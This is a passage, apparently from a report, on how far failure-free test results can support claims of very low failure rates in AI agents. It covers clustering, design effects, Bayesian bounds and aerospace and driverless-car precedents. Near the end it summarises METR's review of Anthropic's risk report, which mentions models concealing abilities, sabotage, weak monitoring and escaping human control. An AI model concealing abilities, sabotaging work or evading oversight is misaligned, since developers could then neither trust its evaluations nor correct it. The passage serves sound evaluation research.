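| User | One employee writes approval notes that the agent misreads |
| Day | The supplier database is out of date for a few hours |
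| Model version | An update makes the agent less strict about duplicate invoices |

Every invoice belongs to one group of each kind, so the owner can analyse the same results in all six ways. It helps to record the labels and decide which groupings matter before the test, because someone who searches long enough afterwards will find a grouping in which the failures look clustered.

A test can reveal clustering only if it includes several groups of the relevant kind. If all 30,000 invoices go through one model version on one day, the owner learns nothing about how much the failure rate differs between versions or days.

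### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance).

At ρ = 0, two invoices from the same supplier are no more alike than two from different suppliers. At ρ = 1, the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. (This ρ describes the outcomes themselves, so its values are not interchangeable with those in the lenders' formula.)

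With groups of m cases each, the usual estimate is

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W).

B is the mean square between groups, which measures how far the groups' failure rates are from the overall rate. W is the mean square within groups, which measures how much outcomes differ inside a group. If groups differ only by chance, B and W are about equal and ρ is near zero.

Suppose the owner checks 50 invoices from each of 40 suppliers for a minor error, such as a misread reference number. The agent makes one error in 50 invoices for 35 of the suppliers and 12 in 50 for the other five. Then B is 0.271, W is 0.041 and ρ is about 0.10. Even with a correlation this low, the agent errs twelve times as often with some suppliers as with others.

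### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The total number of failures in a group of m cases has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent cases would give mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. For K groups of m cases, that is

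effective sample size = Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As m grows, this approaches K/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.1, each supplier can contribute at most as much information about the failure rate as 10 independent invoices would, however many of its invoices the owner tests. Adding new suppliers raises this limit. If groups differ in size, the average size is a reasonable value for m, unless a few groups dominate the sample.

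Even a small ρ can have a large effect when groups are large. The uneven agent, which gets 5% of invoices wrong on one day in 1,000, has a ρ of about 0.025 when the owner groups its invoices by day. But each day contains a million invoices, so the design effect is about 25,000. The standard deviation grows by the square root of the design effect, or about 158, so the uneven agent's daily error count has a standard deviation of about 1,580, compared with 10 for the steady agent.

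### Thirty suppliers, two answers

Suppose the agent processes 30,000 test invoices, 1,000 from each of 30 suppliers, and makes no wrongful payments. If the invoices were independent, this result would support the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, and the effective sample size is 30,000/100.9, or about 297. By the zero-failure rule, 297 clean invoices support a limit of about 1%, which is about a hundred times the rate the owner will accept.

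A more detailed calculation uses the beta-binomial model. Each supplier has its own failure rate, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average rate is p, and ρ determines how far suppliers spread around it. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)s, the chance that all m invoices from one supplier are clean is

b/s × (b + 1)/(s + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(s + m − 1).

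Here s is 9. If the agent's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, b is 8.9991 and the product over 1,000 invoices is 0.9957. The chance that all 30 suppliers are clean is 0.9957^30, or about 88%. An agent at the limit would therefore probably pass, but one at ten times the limit would also pass 28% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 5% only at a rate of about 0.23%, or 2,300 wrongful payments a day, so the test rules out rates above that.

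The answers of 1% and 0.23% differ because variance and the chance of a clean sample depend on the clustering in different ways. Variance depends heavily on the worst suppliers, so one supplier with 500 failures adds more to it than fifty suppliers with 10 each. A clean sample requires only that no supplier has any failures. In the beta-binomial model, a supplier with at least one failure has about 23 on average. The calculation with the effective sample size treats failures as if they arrived in batches of about 101, and fewer, larger batches are easier to miss.

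Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic when used this way, and the beta-binomial model the principled route. But the beta-binomial answer depends on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors on invoices from most suppliers but fails on 10% of those from a few bad ones. This also gives ρ of about 0.1, but now the test misses the problem whenever none of the 30 suppliers is bad. A clean result then rules out only average failure rates above 0.95%, close to the 1% given by the effective sample size. With groups this large, no other pattern with the same average and the same ρ is more likely to produce a clean sample. The 1% figure is therefore safer to report, unless the owner has evidence that failure rates across suppliers roughly follow a beta distribution.

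By both methods, testing invoices from new suppliers is more informative than testing more from existing ones. Another 30,000 clean invoices from the same 30 suppliers would raise the effective sample size from 297 to 299, while 30,000 from 30 new suppliers would raise it to 595. In the beta-binomial model, the extra invoices would lower the limit from 0.23% to 0.20% if they came from existing suppliers and to 0.12% if they came from new ones.

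Published safety tests may need a similar adjustment. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to keep the risk of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and notes that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. This assumes the prompts are roughly independent. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed.

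### A clean sample cannot reveal ρ

The calculations above took ρ = 0.1 as given. The clean invoices could not have supplied it. When nothing fails, the variance between suppliers and the variance within them are both zero, and the formula for ρ gives 0/0. A clean sample is what an agent that never fails would produce. It is also what an agent would often produce if its many failures were all at suppliers outside the test. The answer depends strongly on which ρ the owner assumes:

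| ρ | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Limit from beta-binomial model | Chance that an agent at 1 in 10,000 passes (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2,730 | 0.11% | 0.042% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 589 | 0.51% | 0.13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 297 | 1.0% | 0.23% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.68% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 4.9% | 1.3% | 98% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 99.7% |

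The two methods agree when invoices are independent and when each supplier's invoices either all fail or all succeed. Between these extremes, they differ by up to a factor of about four. Uncertainty about ρ matters more than the choice of method. Even at ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to tell from zero in a small trial, the more cautious limit is eleven times as high as for independent invoices.

The owner has to get ρ from somewhere else. They can measure it on milder failures that are common enough to count, like the misread reference numbers, or use results from earlier versions of the agent. If neither is possible, they can assume a value and state that it is an assumption.

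Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested how well values of ρ borrowed from other systems work. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen AI systems to estimate how much success varied between repositories, then predicted how much less precise a 40-task test would be if its tasks came from only a few repositories. For tests with at least two repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Predictions based on three earlier systems were nearly as accurate as those based on ten.

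This supports using earlier versions, but the prediction was for a typical system. Across individual systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, a factor of ten. An owner whose new version differs a lot from the old one should probably use a value from the high end of the range measured on earlier versions.

Estimating ρ from milder failures has less support. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 between variants of the same problem when the model had one try. When failure meant getting all 16 tries wrong, which is rarer, the estimate for the same model and problems fell to 0.28 and ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which problems Qiu used. A ρ for misread reference numbers may therefore be a poor guide to the ρ for wrongful payments. Using it is still better than assuming zero, particularly if the owner checks whether the mild and serious failures have similar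 causes.

The claim should state the value of ρ it assumes, whichever source the owner uses. For example, it could say "at most 1%, at 95% confidence, if ρ between invoices from one supplier is no more than 0.1". This wording is clumsy, but a reader who disagrees with the 0.1 can work out a different limit.

### How strongly failures cluster in practice

Asking a model the same question again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three versions of the instructions, for 52,500 ratings in all. On the 150 items where half of the answers were correct, the correlation ρ between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were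 worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If ρ stays the same with more ratings, unlimited ratings would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

When Zhang and Martinez fitted a binomial model that treated the ratings as independent, its 95% intervals for how often the judges accepted a bad answer missed the true value in all 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial model contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced items but only 12 of 21 on a harder set. In simulations, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the judges' errors when ρ was 0.75 or more.

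The same issue arises in *GYROval* (2026), which uses 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model to test the cultural values that language models express. At the most deterministic setting, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so counting each run as a separate observation would make standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Questions from a common template can be almost as repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the benchmark gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions would. A model that scores 75% has a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the clustering is ignored. Three leading models that had appeared to rank in a clear order scored too close together to separate.

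On Qiu's school mathematics problems, a small mathematics model's score varied more when the 100 test problems came from fewer templates. The standard deviation from one draw of problems to the next was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates of 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% error bars were about the same width in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

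Broader groups tend to have a lower ρ, but they are also larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined whether MMLU-Pro, an exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, was big enough to separate neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking. Here ρ describes the difference between two models' scores, and its median across the nine pairs was 0.001. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, ρ was 0.036, which with about 859 questions per subject produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to separate them from 432 to 13,621. Accounting for clustering by subject increased the number of pairs for which the exam was too small from four to six.

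| Cases in a group | Typical group size | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one item (Zhang and Martinez) | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 |
| Questions from one rule (*DiagnosticIQ*) | 45 | 0.87 to 0.91 | about 40 |
| Variants of one mathematics template (Qiu) | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| Tasks from one code repository (Qiu) | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Questions in one exam subject, difference between two models (Kotawala) | 859 | up to 0.036 | up to 31.5 |

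The choice of groups affects the result. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by difficulty instead of subject, all nine pairs were unresolved. With random groups, the number of unresolved pairs returned to four, as expected. An owner can run the same check by shuffling the supplier labels. If ρ stays high after the shuffle, the calculation contains an error.

A high ρ also does not prove that failures within a group share a cause. Qiu grouped another set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and got a ρ of 0.40, but ordinary error bars were too narrow only when the mix of subjects and difficulty changed from one test to the next. If large invoices are simply harder than small ones, the owner can fix the proportion of each in the test and then look for clustering by supplier.

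### Failing the same tasks or failing at random

Two agents can have the same failure rate and need very different tests. One always fails the same 10% of tasks, and the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone can't tell them apart. They propose running each task several times and calculating

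outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The first agent has q equal to 0 or 1 on every task, so its consistency is 1. The second has q = 0.9 on every task, which gives 0.8², or 0.64. In terms of runs grouped by task, ρ is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one with 165 research and file-handling tasks and one with 26 customer service tasks. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. Outcome consistency was still low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the 24 months in which companies released these models, accuracy rose much faster than reliability overall. The newest models were from mid-2026, and each benchmark used only one way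 of connecting the model to its tools, so other agents may behave differently.

An agent that always fails on the same kind of invoice is easier to manage than one that fails at random once the invoice owner has found that kind, because staff can handle those invoices themselves. Until then it is more dangerous, because a large batch of those invoices would all fail together. Rerunning the same test invoices would not help the owner find the kind that fails. The ordinary zero-failure rule applies to an agent that fails at random, but the owner cannot safely leave any category of invoice to it.

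*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The exam has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and at least three of four people had solved one prompt from each family. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of being right on all 16 tries, four at each prompt in a family, averaged 85.8%.

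Independent failures would have made that gap wider. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its failures were independent, it would have gotten all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its failures were mostly on the same few prompts. It succeeded at least once in four tries on 97.9% of prompts and all four times on 97.5%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the same figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so it often failed at prompts it could also get right. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

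Failures clustered much less between related prompts. Within a family, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top twelve models, and most families with any failure had only one troublesome prompt. Testing several variants of a case can therefore be worthwhile, even though running the same variant several times may not be. But these values may not apply to everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed.

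### The dispute over error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to the testing of language models. The ordinary standard error assumes that each question is independent. Miller's version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score and the sum covers all pairs i and j in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Nobody has to estimate ρ separately. On real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which translates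 each mathematics question into several languages, and 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that such intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages follow a bell curve only in large samples. They simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. Both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should have. Clustered standard errors are also useless when a model gets every question right, because the interval shrinks to zero width. In the invoice test, every score equals the average, so each term in Miller's formula is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%.

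Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for the failure rate and for how much groups differ, then updates both with the data. In their simulations with grouped questions, only this method's intervals were right at every sample size. Those tests favored the model because the data were generated from its own starting assumptions, but Bowyer and colleagues report that it generally did no worse than the older methods when the assumptions were wrong.

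For a clean sample, though, the starting assumptions determine the answer. The default assumptions in Bowyer and colleagues' model imply a median ρ of about 0.6 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. Applied to the 30,000 clean invoices, they produce a 95% upper limit of roughly 5%, about twenty times the 0.23% that follows from fixing ρ at 0.1. Both limits are valid under their assumptions, so an owner who uses the Bayesian method should choose the starting range for ρ deliberately and report it.

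A simpler, non-Bayesian option is to put the effective sample size into a Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width even when nothing fails. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) does this and reduces the effective sample size a little further when there are few groups. With 30 suppliers, that correction takes it from 297 to about 273. In simulations with 5 to 50 groups, a success rate of 90% and ρ of about 0.1, the adjusted intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Anglin estimated ρ from the failures in each sample, so an owner whose sample has no failures would again have to supply a value for ρ.

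The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the older methods for benchmarks with thousands of examples. The number of groups seems to matter most. DROP has 588 passages, which is plenty for clustered standard errors, while MMLU-Pro has more questions but only 14 subjects. Qiu's results support this. A method that estimated the clustering from the test itself produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time with 10 mathematics templates, and 53% of the time with two code repositories. Widening ordinary intervals with a ρ from outside the test raised both rates to between 93% and 98%. When a test has few groups or no failures, a good outside estimate of ρ helps the owner more than a better formula.

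### Choosing how many groups and how many cases

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with a clean sample, at 95% confidence and ρ = 0.1, the owner needs:

| Invoices per supplier | Suppliers, by effective sample size | Total invoices | Suppliers, by beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 10 | 5,692 | 56,920 | 4,283 |
| 100 | 3,266 | 326,600 | 1,308 |
| 1,000 | 3,023 | 3,023,000 | 697 |

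One invoice per supplier needs the fewest invoices, but adding a supplier may be expensive if someone has to obtain its contracts and work out the right answers. Survey statisticians have a formula for this trade-off. If a new group costs c times as much as another case in an old group, the most efficient group size for estimating a rate is

m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If adding a supplier costs as much as checking 100 invoices, the best number of invoices to test per supplier, m, is √(100 × 9), or 30. The owner would need about 3,900 suppliers, and the test would cost as much as checking 506,000 invoices. Testing either one or 1,000 invoices per supplier would cost about six times as much. At ρ = 0.5, the best m falls to 10.

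A pilot can provide ρ for this calculation. Qiu recommends including several cases from each of at least 15 groups, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions. Qiu also advises keeping those groups out of the main test. The pilot for the mathematics problems took 2,560 model runs, while a single full evaluation took 1,600, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the owner will reuse the result, for example when testing every new version.

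The calculation assumes that the tested suppliers stand in for many others, so it changes if the required number of suppliers exceeds the number the company has. Anglin notes that the adjustment for groups is for results that have to extend to groups outside the data. If the company has only 30 suppliers and will not take on any more, a random sample from each leaves no supplier untested, and the 30,000 clean invoices support the original limit as far as suppliers are concerned. When the test covers a large share of the groups but not all of them, the right adjustment is somewhere between none and the full one. Qiu found that ignoring this made predictions wrong by 13% to 35%.

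Adding suppliers to the sample does not help with causes that affect all suppliers at once. For those causes, the relevant group is the day or the model version, and the owner cannot add more of either at will. To rule out bad days as frequent as the uneven agent's (1 in 1,000), the owner would need 2,995 clean days in a row, which is more than eight years of testing an agent that never changed.

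## What failure-free testing can prove about very low rates

The invoice owner can test the limit on the average with about 30,000 clean invoices if they are independent, and more if they cluster, so the obstacle is mostly money. The event limit is much harder to test. It allows more than 1,000 wrongful payments on only one day in 36,500, so the test has to count days, and the zero-failure rule requires about 109,000 days without such an event, or about 300 years.

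### The arithmetic of life-critical software

Aerospace engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test software that may have only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, that means one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Testers who run several copies side by side can expect to wait this long for the first failure:

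| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a rough idea of the rate, so a good estimate would take even longer than waiting for the first failure. Fault-tolerant aircraft computers were also so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

AI agents are easy to copy, but if 10,000 copies of the invoice agent run on the same day, their 10,000 days of work all happen under that day's conditions.

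Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day but can be tested at ten inputs a second needs only about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. An owner who could simulate a full day of invoices in one second could run 109,000 days in about 30 hours. But the simulated days would contain only the causes of failure that someone had thought to include, and the owner is mostly worried about the others.

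Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

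Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record tells someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after t clean hours the chance of s more clean hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run without failure for some period therefore has an even chance of running without failure for the same length of time again. For a 95% chance, the failure-free period must be 19 times as long as the period ahead, so the invoice owner would need 190 years without failure to be 95% sure of ten more. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and is then confident that it will run for a billion without failure must have been almost as confident before the test.

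Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and analysis of a system's structure. They found that combining this evidence with tests raises the reliability an assessor can justify, but not to the levels that the most critical systems require. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly writes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

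Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Society could relax the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or it could stop expecting experiments to establish the failure rate and rely on reasoning about the design. Johnson and Butler developed the second option in *Design for Validation*. They called for mathematical proofs that the software meets its specification, and for designs with few interacting parts, so that such proofs are feasible. That advice is hard to apply to a large AI model, whose behaviour nobody can yet prove correct, but it can be applied to the ordinary software around the model.

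### Driverless cars and the value of prior evidence

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developer would need

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A commercial fleet of 3,000 could do it in five months, but a fleet of that size is hardly a test before release.

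The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it reached the road. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in its prior, the assumptions it starts from. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. The invented detail can then determine the answer, as with the 30,000 clean invoices.

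*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor asserts only what they can defend. In the main example, they assert a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate any real car could achieve. From all the priors that fit those assertions, the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, and reports that confidence.

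Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most p, and the car has driven n clean miles. The least favourable prior then has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal, so that the good cars are as bad as the assertion allows. It puts the rest just above p, where bad cars are hardest to tell from good ones. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

and the number of miles needed for confidence c is about

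n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who is 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who is 50% sure beforehand needs 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

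The method greatly reduces the driving required, but the assessor had most of the confidence before the test began. Going from 90% to 95% confidence changes the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the 69 million miles of driving only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no miles. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test.

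Deaths during the test change the picture:

| Claimed limit, deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths in the test | Classical method | All rates equally likely beforehand | Conservative method, θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million miles | 275 million | 69 million |
| 0.412 | 1 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.872 | 43 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

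The classical figures in the last two rows are low partly because they are for showing that the cars are safer than human drivers (1.09), which is easier than showing that they meet the limit in the first column.

The conservative figures are high because even one death changes which prior is least favourable. The 90% moves to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the car is good. With a floor of one in 10¹² miles, the 3.88 billion would fall to about 2.2 billion. An assessor who uses this method after a failure has to justify the choice of floor, which made almost no difference before the failure.

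Even slight doubt about a software update can require many more miles of testing. Suppose a developer replaces the software after 69 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million failure-free miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor is now relying on a fairly weak belief about the update instead of a strong one about the design.

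An owner who is already 90% sure that the invoice agent fails on no more than 1 invoice in a million needs only about 7,500 clean invoices, instead of 29,956, to support the limit of 1 in 10,000. To support the event limit, an owner who is already 90% sure that bad days come no more than once in 10,000 years would still need 75 clean years.

The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor doesn't specify, but it accepts the 90% as given. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so using it to calculate the expected rate makes the system look safer than the assessor's assertions justify.

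### The evidential ceiling

Kaur judges a test by its evidential ceiling, which is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of an unacceptable failure rate against an acceptable one, given the number of trials testers can run. Kaur's main examples compare a rate p with half that rate, because companies often report that they have halved the rate of harmful answers.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio: the chance of a clean test at the higher rate, divided by the chance at the lower one. If the lower rate is r times the higher one, then for n independent trials

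Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

In a test of 520 prompts, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of giving none, and a model with half that rate has a 7.4% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 0.07. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was equally likely at either rate, so the tester would learn nothing about which rate was correct. With a ratio of 0.07, a tester who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now be 93% sure of the lower one.

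At failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean test are 59% and 77%, a ratio of 0.77. A clean test would therefore raise the same tester's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only 56%.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the system is unsafe are O before the test, then τ = 1/(L × O). At even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. The test then requires 915 trials without a failure at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1%, 92,097 at 0.01% and 921,028 at 0.001%.

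At the invoice owner's limit of 0.01%, this standard takes about three times as many invoices as the zero-failure rule, because it requires stronger evidence and compares the agent with one only twice as good. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, they can't show that the failure rate is as low as 0.001%. Kaur's advice in such cases is to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to say which other evidence the claim relies on.

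### When one failure outweighs a clean test

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean test, depending on how many failures the tester had reason to expect. For 520 prompts, Kaur's results translate into these changes in the odds:

| Rates compared | Failures expected at the higher rate | Effect of a clean test | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
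| 0.5% and 0.25% | 2.6 | 3.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.052 | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.95 times toward the higher rate |

At 1%, a tester expects about five failures, so seeing none is surprising and informative. Seeing one is also reassuring, because it is closer to the 2.6 failures expected at the lower rate. At 0.01%, almost any model would produce a clean test, so a clean test is weak evidence. A failure is rare at both rates but about twice as likely at the higher one, so seeing one nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

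The two results carry equal weight at a rate of about

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and a halved rate. At that point the tester expects about 0.7 failures. A larger test moves the crossing to a lower rate, so a clean result remains worth reporting for rarer failures.

All this applies to deciding which of two failure rates is right. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles it, whatever the failure rate and however many other trials were clean. A single failure is therefore much more damaging to a developer's claim that something cannot happen than to a claim that it is rare.

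### What depends on independence

RAND's mileage, the conservative Bayesian figures, Kaur's sample sizes and the crossing point all depend on trials being approximately independent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for cars, but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. In a fleet running the same software, one fault can affect every car in the same week of snow.

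In the earlier example, clustering reduced 520 prompts in groups of ten to the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. With 274, a clean test at 1% changes the odds by a factor of about 4 instead of 13.7, and the crossing point rises from 0.13% to 0.25%.

Clustering only increases the amount of testing needed, so the calculation is still right when it shows that a test is too small, but it may be wrong when it shows that a test is large enough. Butler and Finelli's hundred thousand years and the invoice owner's 300 are therefore best read as minimums.

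### METR's review of a claim about catastrophe

We can't estimate the rate of some events by counting them, because even one occurrence would be too many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument consists of linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour.

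METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

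Their most serious criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Kaur's terms, a method that gives a reassuring result whether the risk is high or low has a likelihood ratio near 1, so repeating it does not help.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

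METR (2026) also relied partly on a clean record in its February review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but would have been less confident without several weeks of use free of major incidents. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent misbehaviour. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, however, on their own they give only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean. A model that misbehaves only in a rare situation could easily go several weeks without a major incident.

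In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet audit such claims properly, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. By contrast, an auditor who checks the invoice agent against a limit of 1 in 10,000 knows what would count as exceeding it.

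### Whether other evidence can carry the claim

Claims about very rare failures need not rest on testing alone. Engineers also know how a system works, and that knowledge can rule out failures that a test would take centuries to find. Such evidence is stronger when it limits what can go wrong than when it gives several reasons to expect that things will go right.

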